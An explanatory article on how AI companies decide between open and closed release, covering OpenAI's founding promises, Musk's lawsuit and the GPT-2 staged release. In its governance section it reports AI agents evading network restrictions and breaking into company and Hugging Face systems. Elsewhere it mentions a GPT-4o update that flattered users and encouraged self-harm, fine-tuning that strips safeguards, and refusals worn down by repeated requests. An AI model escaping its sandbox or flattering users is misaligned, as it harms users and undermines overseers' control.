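# Open versus closed development at AI companies: how disputes over openness and control shape safety decisions

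## What AI companies can open or close, and who decides

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies decide how much of their work other people may use, study or copy. Most of these decisions concern a model, a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, computer code or images. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A company can let anyone download the weights, which makes the model open-weight, or keep them and control who uses the model, which makes it closed. The choice matters most for frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, because an ability such as finding software flaws helps attackers as well as the people who fix those flaws.

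Most downloadable models are not fully "open source", although journalists and companies often call them that. Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, that most developers publish the weights without the training code or data. Some also attach licences that restrict what users may do.

### Four kinds of openness

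The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Each has different effects, so a company might do well to share one and withhold another. The disputes at today's AI companies concern four things that should be distinguished: a company's research, the weights of its models, the use of those models, and its internal workings and safety records, which it can open to inspectors.

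Suppose a hypothetical company sells use of Alder, a model that writes software, to any customer. It publishes a paper on how it taught Alder to refuse requests for malicious code, but keeps the weights on its own servers and declines an outside safety institute's request for the full test results. Alder is open in use, partly open in research, and closed in its weights and records. The company could instead have posted the weights for anyone to download and published nothing else. The press would call that version of Alder open, although outsiders would still not know what the company's tests had found.

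Companies can also publish some parts of their research and withhold others. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, separates material that helps outsiders judge a model's risks, such as test results and documentation of the data, from material that helps them build a copy, such as training code and settings. Companies may withhold the code and settings for commercial reasons, and because people who copy a model may use it to cause harm.

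A company can let outsiders inspect its records and model weights without publishing either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders can rarely tell from public information exactly how a safety test was run, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. It recommends that independent auditors examine a model's internals, the training process and the minutes of decisions, and interview staff, under terms that protect trade secrets. At present, private contracts set most of the terms for outside access, and the company has a large say in what outsiders examine, when they do it and what they may publish. Public disclosure has meanwhile declined. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores major AI companies on what they make public, the average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and not far above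 the 37 of 2023.

### From internal use to published weights

AI companies normally use a new model in their own work first, which is called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that all of the most advanced future systems will start this way. Outsiders have little influence over this stage. Companies often fix faults in a public product after people complain, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that internal use produces no comparable pressure, even though it shapes what the company will sell later.

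A company can give outsiders different degrees of access to a model. Solaiman describes a gradient of six levels, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale of seven. The steps below draw on both but list restricted access, meaning use by approved organisations only, as a separate step. An API is an interface that lets other programs send requests to the model, and fine-tuning is further training on examples that the user chooses.

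| Step | What outsiders can do | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Nothing; they may not know that the model exists | Change, pause or delete it |
| Restricted access | Use it, if the company has approved them | Pick users, watch use, cut anyone off |
| Hosted access | Use it through the company's website or app | Filter requests, ban accounts, withdraw the model |
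| API access | Build it into their own products | The same, and limit the volume of requests |
| Fine-tuning through the API | Adapt its behaviour on the company's servers | Check and refuse the training examples |
| Published weights | Download, run, alter and pass on copies | Issue a newer version; ask hosting sites to remove copies |
| Published weights, data and code | Study how the company made it and try to rebuild it | The same |

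A company can stop at any step or skip several. In a staged release, it moves from weaker to stronger versions or from few users to many, and looks for misuse between stages. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Staged release only works while the company keeps control of the weights. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and according to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days later.

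A company can open a closed model whenever it likes, but publishing the weights is the one step that nobody can reverse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk. That view has some credibility because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open models itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it is an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

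Keeping a model's weights closed does not guarantee safety, because anyone who stole them would have the model without its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers.

### The safety case for openness

One argument for outside scrutiny is that it can correct a developer's wishful thinking about safety. Bostrom observed that developers get plenty of objective feedback about whether their systems work but much less about whether they are safe, which leaves more room for wishful thinking about safety. Outsiders may also care more about safety than the company does, because everyone benefits from it and no single firm can capture the gain. Bostrom noted that this second reason can become an argument against openness if the company is unusually conscientious,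 because opening the work then lets in people who are less so.

Open weights also allow safety research that an API does not. Interpretability research, the study of the computations inside a model, generally needs the weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that companies regularly retire closed models, and researchers then cannot repeat their own experiments. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model of January 2025, with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Some questions also require the training data. Without it, an outsider cannot tell whether a model did well on a test because it was trained on the questions.

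Openness also affects who holds power. The owner of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable for everyone who depends on it, while users of open weights can set their own limits. Bostrom thought openness would make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, though the extent of this effect is doubtful. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to do little to reduce concentration in the markets for chips and computing, and Bostrom noted that computing power matters more once everyone has the same algorithms, which favours those who are already rich.

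### The safety case for control

Most of a company's defences against misuse work only while the company runs the model itself. Filters on requests, monitoring and account bans all disappear when someone downloads the weights. The model's training to refuse remains, but fine-tuning can remove it. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removing them laborious. Sometimes fine-tuning isn't even necessary. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in mid-2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models hacking tasks. The open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

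The most promising countermeasure is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, leaving less to recover. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this can resist malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Casper and colleagues report good results for knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but also one attempt, on gpt-oss, that did not work. Filtering is also poorly suited to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

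Bostrom's chief objection to openness was that giving everyone the same algorithms and code narrows the gap between the leading developers. If making an otherwise finished system safe takes another six months, a developer with a comfortable lead can take that time, but one in a close race would lose the lead to somebody less careful. Safety measures that make the system slower pose the same problem. Companies could share freely while dangerous systems are far off and close up later, but Bostrom also saw that a company that reserves the right to close cannot offer its openness as a credible promise to share the benefits.

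These arguments conflict less often than they appear to. Bostrom's fear of a race applies mainly to sharing code and scientific results, and he thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good as long as it revealed little else. Much of the case for outside scrutiny supports giving inspectors and qualified researchers access, which a company can do without publishing weights. Such access does less to address concerns about power, because the company still controls the model.

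### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed assessing the marginal risk of publishing a model's weights, meaning the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools and models. They did so because showing that someone could do harm with a model doesn't settle whether to publish it, since the same is true of a search engine. Alder's ability to explain a break-in technique that any textbook covers would add little to the risk of publishing its weights, but an ability to find new flaws in a bank's software may add a lot if no other downloadable model has it.

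Their framework has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, estimates the risk without open models, lists existing defences, looks for evidence of the marginal risk that open models add, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because such tools had existed for years, defenders used them too, and no attacker was known to have succeeded with an open model. They found a considerable marginal risk for faked sexual images of real people, because open image generators had made the fakes far easier to produce, victims had already suffered, and good defences were hard to find.

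The verdict on security flaws dates from February 2024 and does not apply to current models. AISI's tests included a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older. Across its tests, AISI put the leading open models four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of the models' skill than of the damage they would do. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems. Publishing the weights of a frontier model removes that time, so it harms defenders much more than publishing a model no better than those already available for download.

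The choice of baseline therefore matters a great deal, and a baseline made of earlier models rises with every release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that developers who compare each new open model with the previous one could let total risk grow exponentially. If each of ten releases adds 5 per cent to the risk left by the one before, total risk ends up about 63 per cent higher, even though nobody approved an increase of more than 5 per cent at any step. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommended fixing a tolerable level of risk in advance and measuring each addition against that. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their own method cannot weigh the risk of a release against its benefits or deal with dangers that nobody has thought of. The method narrows the dispute to a comparison that evidence can inform, but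 somebody still has to decide whether to release the model.

### Who can say no

In most companies the board of directors has final authority. It appoints the chief executive and can forbid a release. Real control may therefore lie with whoever chooses the directors: a founder who holds most of the votes, a parent company, a nonprofit, or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and elects a majority of its board. Governments can restrict or compel a release within their territory. Employees rarely have a formal vote, but they can refuse to do the work, resign or go to the press.

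Some AI companies are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. This duty does not specify how much the purpose should count, so directors can fulfil it and still approve a release that their own safety staff oppose.

Executives make the day-to-day decisions. Anthropic's safety policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), required the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy to decide whether to deploy a model, and to share that decision with the board and the trust before going ahead. Under that wording, the directors learn of the decision in time to object, but the company can release the model without their vote.

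A formal right to stop a release is of little use by itself. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) lists information, independence, and enough time to make a difference as the other things its holder needs. An incident at OpenAI shows what can happen when information is missing. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got round network restrictions during the company's internal training and testing and broke into parts of its systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July, so until then anyone with the authority to halt the tests had little reason to use it.

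A person who ought to object to a release is not independent if they owe their job to the person who wants it. Even an independent board needs support, because staff, investors and business partners may refuse to accept its decision to dismiss a chief executive. How long directors have to act depends on what the company is opening. They can withdraw a hosted model after learning of a fault, but they have no such authority over weights once the company has published them. Outside evaluators can warn, and sometimes publish their findings, but Rosenbacke and colleagues found that at most AI companies they cannot stop anything. The researchers would treat any power to stop a company as unproven until somebody has used it or tested it in front of independent observers.

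## OpenAI's founding promise of openness and the lawsuit over it

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who then led the start-up investor Y Combinator. They feared that Google, which owned the AI laboratory DeepMind, would build powerful AI first and keep control of it, and presented an open nonprofit as the alternative. OpenAI now keeps the weights of its best models closed. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and much of the argument since has been about what he and the other founders promised.

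### The founding texts

The founders discussed limits on openness before they announced OpenAI. In June 2015, according to emails collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman proposed an "ongoing conversation" about which work to release as open source, and Musk agreed. That November, Altman planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Musk did not object to this rule, though he disliked other parts of the plan and thought an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

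The public announcement of 11 December 2015 was more generous. OpenAI (2015) promised to share any patents with the world and to "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, though it did not require them to. The founders also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015) reproduced that wording in *OpenAI Announced* the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it a day later. The copy on OpenAI's website now says only "as possible", omitting "safely". The change works against the company, because "safely" was the announcement's only safety limit on sharing.

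OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which created the nonprofit in Delaware, contains a weaker commitment. Under it, the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Directors could keep a great deal secret and still satisfy that wording, because it requires only an attempt and does not define when open-sourcing is applicable.

OpenAI made its firmest promise of openness to the US tax authority. The journalist Thalia Beaty (2024) reported that OpenAI wrote in its 2016 application for tax exemption that it would regularly release its research results and share its software under open-source licences. It also intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property. These plans were compatible, because the owner of a program can license it to everybody, but ownership also allows licensing to a single customer, as OpenAI later did.

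### From sharing the science to sharing the benefits

Three weeks after the announcement, Musk forwarded his co-founders an email from someone whose name is redacted in the court papers. It warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied on 2 January 2016. He considered a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes vastly more capable in a short time. If safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, he argued, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous developer with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

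Promising to share the benefits is very different from promising to publish papers and code, which anyone can check. The founders never agreed on how to tell whether the laboratory had shared the benefits.

Sutskever added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) quoted his email in its public reply to Musk's first lawsuit, but the quotation in its main text ends just before the remark about recruitment. Musk had similarly told Altman, three days before the announcement appeared, that its whole point was to attract top talent. Openness had a competitive purpose from the beginning, because Google could pay researchers more than a nonprofit could, and OpenAI could offer them the freedom to publish instead.

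The founders were also willing to qualify the promise in public. In March 2016 a fact-checker from the magazine *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, drafted an answer, and Musk approved it. Brockman wrote that giving the research away was best for now, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He added that OpenAI would give away the benefits in every case.

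By April 2018 this had become policy. OpenAI's Charter gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was still publishing most of its research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Altman had sent Musk a draft containing the clause on publishing, and Musk replied that it sounded fine.

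The Charter contains no commitment to open source. It gives only safety and security as reasons for publishing less, although OpenAI's leaders had by then also received a competitive argument for doing so. The Charter does not specify how serious a safety or security concern must be to justify secrecy, or who decides.

OpenAI's descriptions of its work changed in the same way. The programmer Simon Willison compared successive versions of its mission statement and found that in 2021 the company dropped its aim to "help the world build safe AI technology" and said it would develop and deploy that technology itself. OpenAI's early promise of openness covered research and code, but in its 2024 reply to Musk, the company presented openness mainly as broad access to its tools, including a free version that hundreds of millions of people used.

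### Who would control the company

Money became a serious problem in 2017. That July, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that the hardware for AGI might cost up to $10 billion. The founders had announced $1 billion in funding commitments, but by OpenAI's account the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

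Musk and the others agreed they needed a for-profit company but not on who would run it. OpenAI says Musk wanted to hold a majority of the shares, control the board initially and be chief executive. His own emails support much of this. On 13 September 2017 he proposed to appoint four directors himself, with three seats for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control". He expected his influence to fall to about 25 per cent as the board grew to 16 members.

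A week later Brockman and Sutskever objected that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an AGI dictatorship, so it should not create a company in which one man could become a dictator if he chose. They also had doubts about Altman and asked why the title of chief executive was so important to him. Musk broke off the talks the same afternoon. He told them to leave or to continue as a nonprofit, and refused to give more money until they committed to stay, saying that otherwise he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". They agreed to keep the nonprofit.

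The truce lasted about four months. In January 2018 Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure against Google. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, suggested in an email that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use the carmaker's revenue to fund its work. Musk forwarded the email, calling it "exactly right". The other co-founders rejected the idea, and Musk left the board in February.

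Openness came up in this dispute only as a competitive problem. Two months before the Charter, Karpathy warned that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google but kept doing research in the open, it might be making matters worse, because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a much larger scale. On the same day, Brockman defended OpenAI's record to Musk, telling him that "we don't encourage paper writing". This is hard to reconcile with the founding announcement, even though OpenAI had also counted blog posts and code as publication.

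### The capped-profit company and Microsoft

In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that was a compromise between a charity and an ordinary company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed cap. For the first investors the cap was 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

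The nonprofit's board also kept control of the new company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to the Charter came before their returns. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it. On paper, the directors who could refuse to release or sell technology did not answer to shareholders. *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025), a law review article, likewise traces the board's control down through a series of companies in which outside investors held an economic interest but no control.

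But investors had other reasons to put money in. Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI who kept Musk informed about it, reported in March 2018 that four or five large companies seemed willing to accept a capped return "just for access reasons". Microsoft became the main such investor, putting in $1 billion in July 2019. In September 2020 it took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable language model. Other customers could send requests to the model through an API, but only Microsoft could use the underlying code in its own products. *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* recounts that Musk tweeted that month that this seemed "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

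A company cannot sell exclusive access to a model that anyone can download. After the Microsoft deal, publishing the weights of a leading model would have cost OpenAI money whether or not the model was dangerous.

### Musk's claims and OpenAI's defence

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, alleging that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). He filed a new case in federal court on 5 August 2024 (Wikipedia, *Musk v. Altman*). By the trial, his claims concerned the charity's money and property more than its source code.

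Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. Someone who accepts a gift for a charitable purpose must use it for that purpose, and Musk argued that he had given $38 million to a nonprofit that would develop AI for the public. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that Altman and Brockman had profited unfairly from his gifts, and accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. OpenAI's early promises about open source could help show what the charity was for, but a court could have found a breach without deciding that OpenAI had to share its code with anyone. Musk wanted more than $130 billion paid back to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the company's 2025 restructuring reversed (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

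OpenAI answered that its mission had not changed and that a nonprofit board still ran the company. Its lawyers argued that Musk's donations were not conditional on OpenAI remaining a nonprofit, that he had pushed for a for-profit company, and that he left when he could not control it. They also pointed out that he sued only after founding a competitor, xAI, in 2023. On openness, the company relied on Sutskever's email and Musk's reply, "Yup".

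### The trial and the verdict

The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Jurors saw hundreds of pages of private messages, along with Brockman's diaries. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit company. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that they credited it with creating value for the nonprofit. Musk told the court that he had been a fool to give "free funding to create a startup", almost exactly what he had written to his co-founders in 2017.

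Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Counting back from his filings, the cut-off dates were August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. Musk said he understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers responded by citing his 2020 tweet, and got him to confirm that he had stopped his quarterly donations in 2017 and stopped paying the office rent in 2020.

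Some evidence fits Musk's account of a late discovery. In October 2022, after all three dates, he texted Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was "a bait and switch". *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* adds that the judge could have ended the case before trial if the timing had been clear. The nine jurors nevertheless decided unanimously on 18 May, after less than two hours, that he had sued too late.

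The jury's verdict was only advisory, because the judge decides claims of this kind. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it, but she accepted it in court, citing "a substantial amount of evidence", and confirmed her decision in a written order two days later.

Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (roughly, "AI lawsuit of the century, to be continued"), a Chinese legal commentary, the first question on the verdict form for each claim was whether Musk had brought it too late. If he had, jurors were to skip the remaining questions on that claim. They found that he had, so they never decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust or whether anyone had been unjustly enriched.

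OpenAI argued that it had remained faithful to its mission, and also that Musk had sued too late because he should have recognised the conduct he complained of by 2021. The two arguments are in tension, though lawyers are allowed to make both. A win on timing would not show whether OpenAI had kept to its mission.

### The appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, but he could not do so immediately because other claims in the case were still open. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, so that he could appeal without waiting for the rest. According to Mondaq's commentary, which covers events up to August 2026, the judge had not entered that judgment and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. xAI has had an appeal before the Ninth Circuit, but in a different case about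 trade secrets, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*.

The rest of the case concerns competition. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted rivals through exclusive licensing, exclusive supply of computing power and limits on where OpenAI's investors could invest. OpenAI has countersued. The judge has expressed doubt about the competition claims, given how fiercely AI companies compete, and in July she appointed a retired judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate. A settlement could end the whole dispute before any court examines the founding promises. An appeal would first have to overcome the finding on timing, and Fortune (2026) reported that the judge expected this to be difficult.

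A donor's lawsuit is an indirect way to hold a charity to its purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's restructuring plans, instead addressed the attorneys general of California and Delaware because they can protect the charity's purpose on the public's behalf.

### Safety or commercial need

The emails show that the founders foresaw secrecy for safety reasons. Altman's consent rule, Sutskever's email and Brockman's draft for *Wired* all date from 2015 and early 2016, before OpenAI had a product or outside investors, so a need to protect revenue cannot explain them. Musk accepted the idea in writing in January 2016, March 2016 and April 2018. If his complaint is that OpenAI broke a promise to publish everything, the record contradicts it. A researcher who joined in 2016 because of the announcement, without seeing the emails, would have had better grounds to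 feel misled.

The claim about the charity is stronger, or at least less damaged by the documents. Musk approved of publishing less, but that did not mean he approved of private investors profiting from the charity's work. His messages from 2017 show him seeking a for-profit company that he would control. This makes him an awkward person to bring the claim, but it does not settle what the charity owed the public.

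It is harder to show that safety motivated OpenAI's later decisions. Sutskever's argument concerned systems close to human-level AI, so it did not apply to the exclusive licence for GPT-3. Fear of misuse does not explain why OpenAI gave the deepest access to its largest investor. The commercial arrangement did have some safety value, because running the model behind an API let OpenAI block abusive users. The timing is also consistent with both safety and commercial motives. OpenAI first withheld a language model on safety grounds, GPT-2, in February 2019, a month before it announced the capped-profit company.

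In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". It did not say which reason applied to which detail, so readers could not tell, for example, whether it had kept the training data secret to prevent harm or to slow down its competitors.

Altman's 2015 plan required the board's consent before OpenAI released something dangerous, but none of the founding texts required anyone to justify keeping something secret. Executives could therefore withhold research for commercial reasons without having to show the board or anyone else that publishing it would be unsafe.

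## GPT-2 and gpt-oss: two decisions about publishing model weights

OpenAI has twice had to decide publicly whether to publish the weights of a general-purpose language model. It announced GPT-2 in February 2019, withheld the full version because it feared misuse, and published it nine months later. It then kept its language models closed until August 2025, when it released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. OpenAI tested gpt-oss far more severely than GPT-2, but in both cases it chose the tests, picked the outside reviewers and made the decision.

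### The February announcement

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2 on 14 February. The company had trained the model only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and found that it could continue a prompt for several paragraphs in a matching style. But it was unreliable. About half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

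OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, flood social media with abuse or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It published a much smaller version and a technical paper, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It cited the Charter's warning that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

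OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped that withholding the model would limit how many organisations did so at first, and give the field time to discuss what to publish. The February post promised a further public discussion in six months but did not promise to release larger versions. In May, OpenAI announced a staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company's main report on the episode, describes February as the first stage of that process. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes the May plan as a change of position, an account that fits the February post better.

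The four versions differ in their number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI's early posts gave slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, and a simple detector |
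| August | 774 million | First edition of the report, and a model agreement for sharing weights with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

Synced (2019) dates the last release to 5 November.

### What the partners found

Between releases, OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to the larger versions: Cornell, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies.

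At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers found news articles written by GPT-2 credible. They gave the model the opening of a real *New York Times* article, let it write the rest and picked the most readable versions. In one group, 72 per cent of readers found these versions credible, compared with 83 per cent for genuine *Times* articles. OpenAI reported these figures in August and said such results made it more cautious about releasing models.

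Kreps and McCain then removed the human selection, which made the test more like mass-produced disinformation, and scored credibility out of 10. The 355-million version got 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Many readers who noticed errors explained them away because the story seemed plausible. In its November announcement, OpenAI cited the small gain between the two largest versions as a reason to publish the full one. The gain was small partly because OpenAI had already raised the baseline by publishing the 774-million version in August. The full model's gain over the 355-million version, the one available before August, was more than four times as large.

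Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing from four ideologies, and it produced consistent propaganda for each. An existing detector missed most of this text but almost never mislabelled human writing as machine-generated. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that if the detector flagged even one or two per cent of the posts from a suspicious network, investigators would have good reason to look further.

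OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. Suppose a website checks 10,000 posts, 100 of them machine-written, with a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. It would flag 95 of the machine-written posts but also 495 genuine ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be genuine. In August OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

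OpenAI also monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse, and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to carry them out. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of GPT-2's release, so OpenAI's warning had probably attracted some of the interest it feared. They acknowledged that this monitoring would miss skilled, state-backed groups, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

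By November, OpenAI had found little misuse, a small gain in credibility and many harmless applications, such as completing computer code and correcting grammar. It also argued that publishing the full model would let researchers use the weights to improve detection and would give the field an example of a completed staged release. The findings on propaganda and detection were reasons against publishing it, and OpenAI reported those too.

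### Copies and critics

Other researchers quickly reproduced GPT-2, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published theirs, partly to show it could be done. OpenAI said in its August post that nobody had yet released a full-size model, and by 29 August MIT Technology Review had quoted Cohen about his copy. Withholding the weights therefore delayed public access to a comparable model by about six months.

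Many specialists thought even that delay was pointless. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction among academics who study language processing as largely negative. Some said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it only to attract media attention. According to IEEE Spectrum, critics also accused the company of breaking with the field's practice of sharing data, code and models, and the researcher Zachary Lipton called the technology "unremarkable". *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, argued the opposite case on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

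Cohen told MIT Technology Review that secrecy slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for recognising their own output. OpenAI's experiments partly contradict him. Its best detector used RoBERTa, an already published model that does not generate text, and RoBERTa detected GPT-2's output better than a GPT-2 of the same size did. Detectors did improve when trained on the largest model's output, but OpenAI had published samples of that output in May. Researchers who wanted to study the model itself had a stronger complaint, because samples could not replace the weights.

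Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the episode as a precedent. He argued that if the field ever built artificial general intelligence, it would need many examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and would have to create them if none existed. Some critics partly agreed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that the staged release had achieved little because the model was so easy to copy, but that later projects might use the same approach. The Allen Institute for AI had already staged the release of its own text generator, Grover, but the institute's chief executive, Oren Etzioni, questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

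The precedent was useful mainly because OpenAI could practise on a model that was unlikely to do serious damage, so being too cautious or not cautious enough would have done little harm. But OpenAI did not release its next language model the same way.

### GPT-3 behind an interface

GPT-3, which OpenAI began offering in June 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Customers could use it only through an API, and at first OpenAI approved each customer individually. The company said it chose an API because sales would help pay for its research, few people could afford to run such a large model, and controlling access would make it easier to respond to misuse.

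With GPT-2, OpenAI had to search public forums for signs of abuse, but every API request to GPT-3 passed through OpenAI's own systems, where it could look for spam or harassment and cut off the customer responsible. It could also charge for each use, so it did not have to give up revenue to protect the public.

An API also creates a risk that published weights do not. Solaiman and colleagues warned in 2019 that a public interface for producing text in bulk would be "a substantial threat", because it would let people without technical skill misuse a language model. OpenAI's API did lower the skill required. Whether it made misuse less likely overall depended on how well the company monitored its customers, which outsiders could not check.

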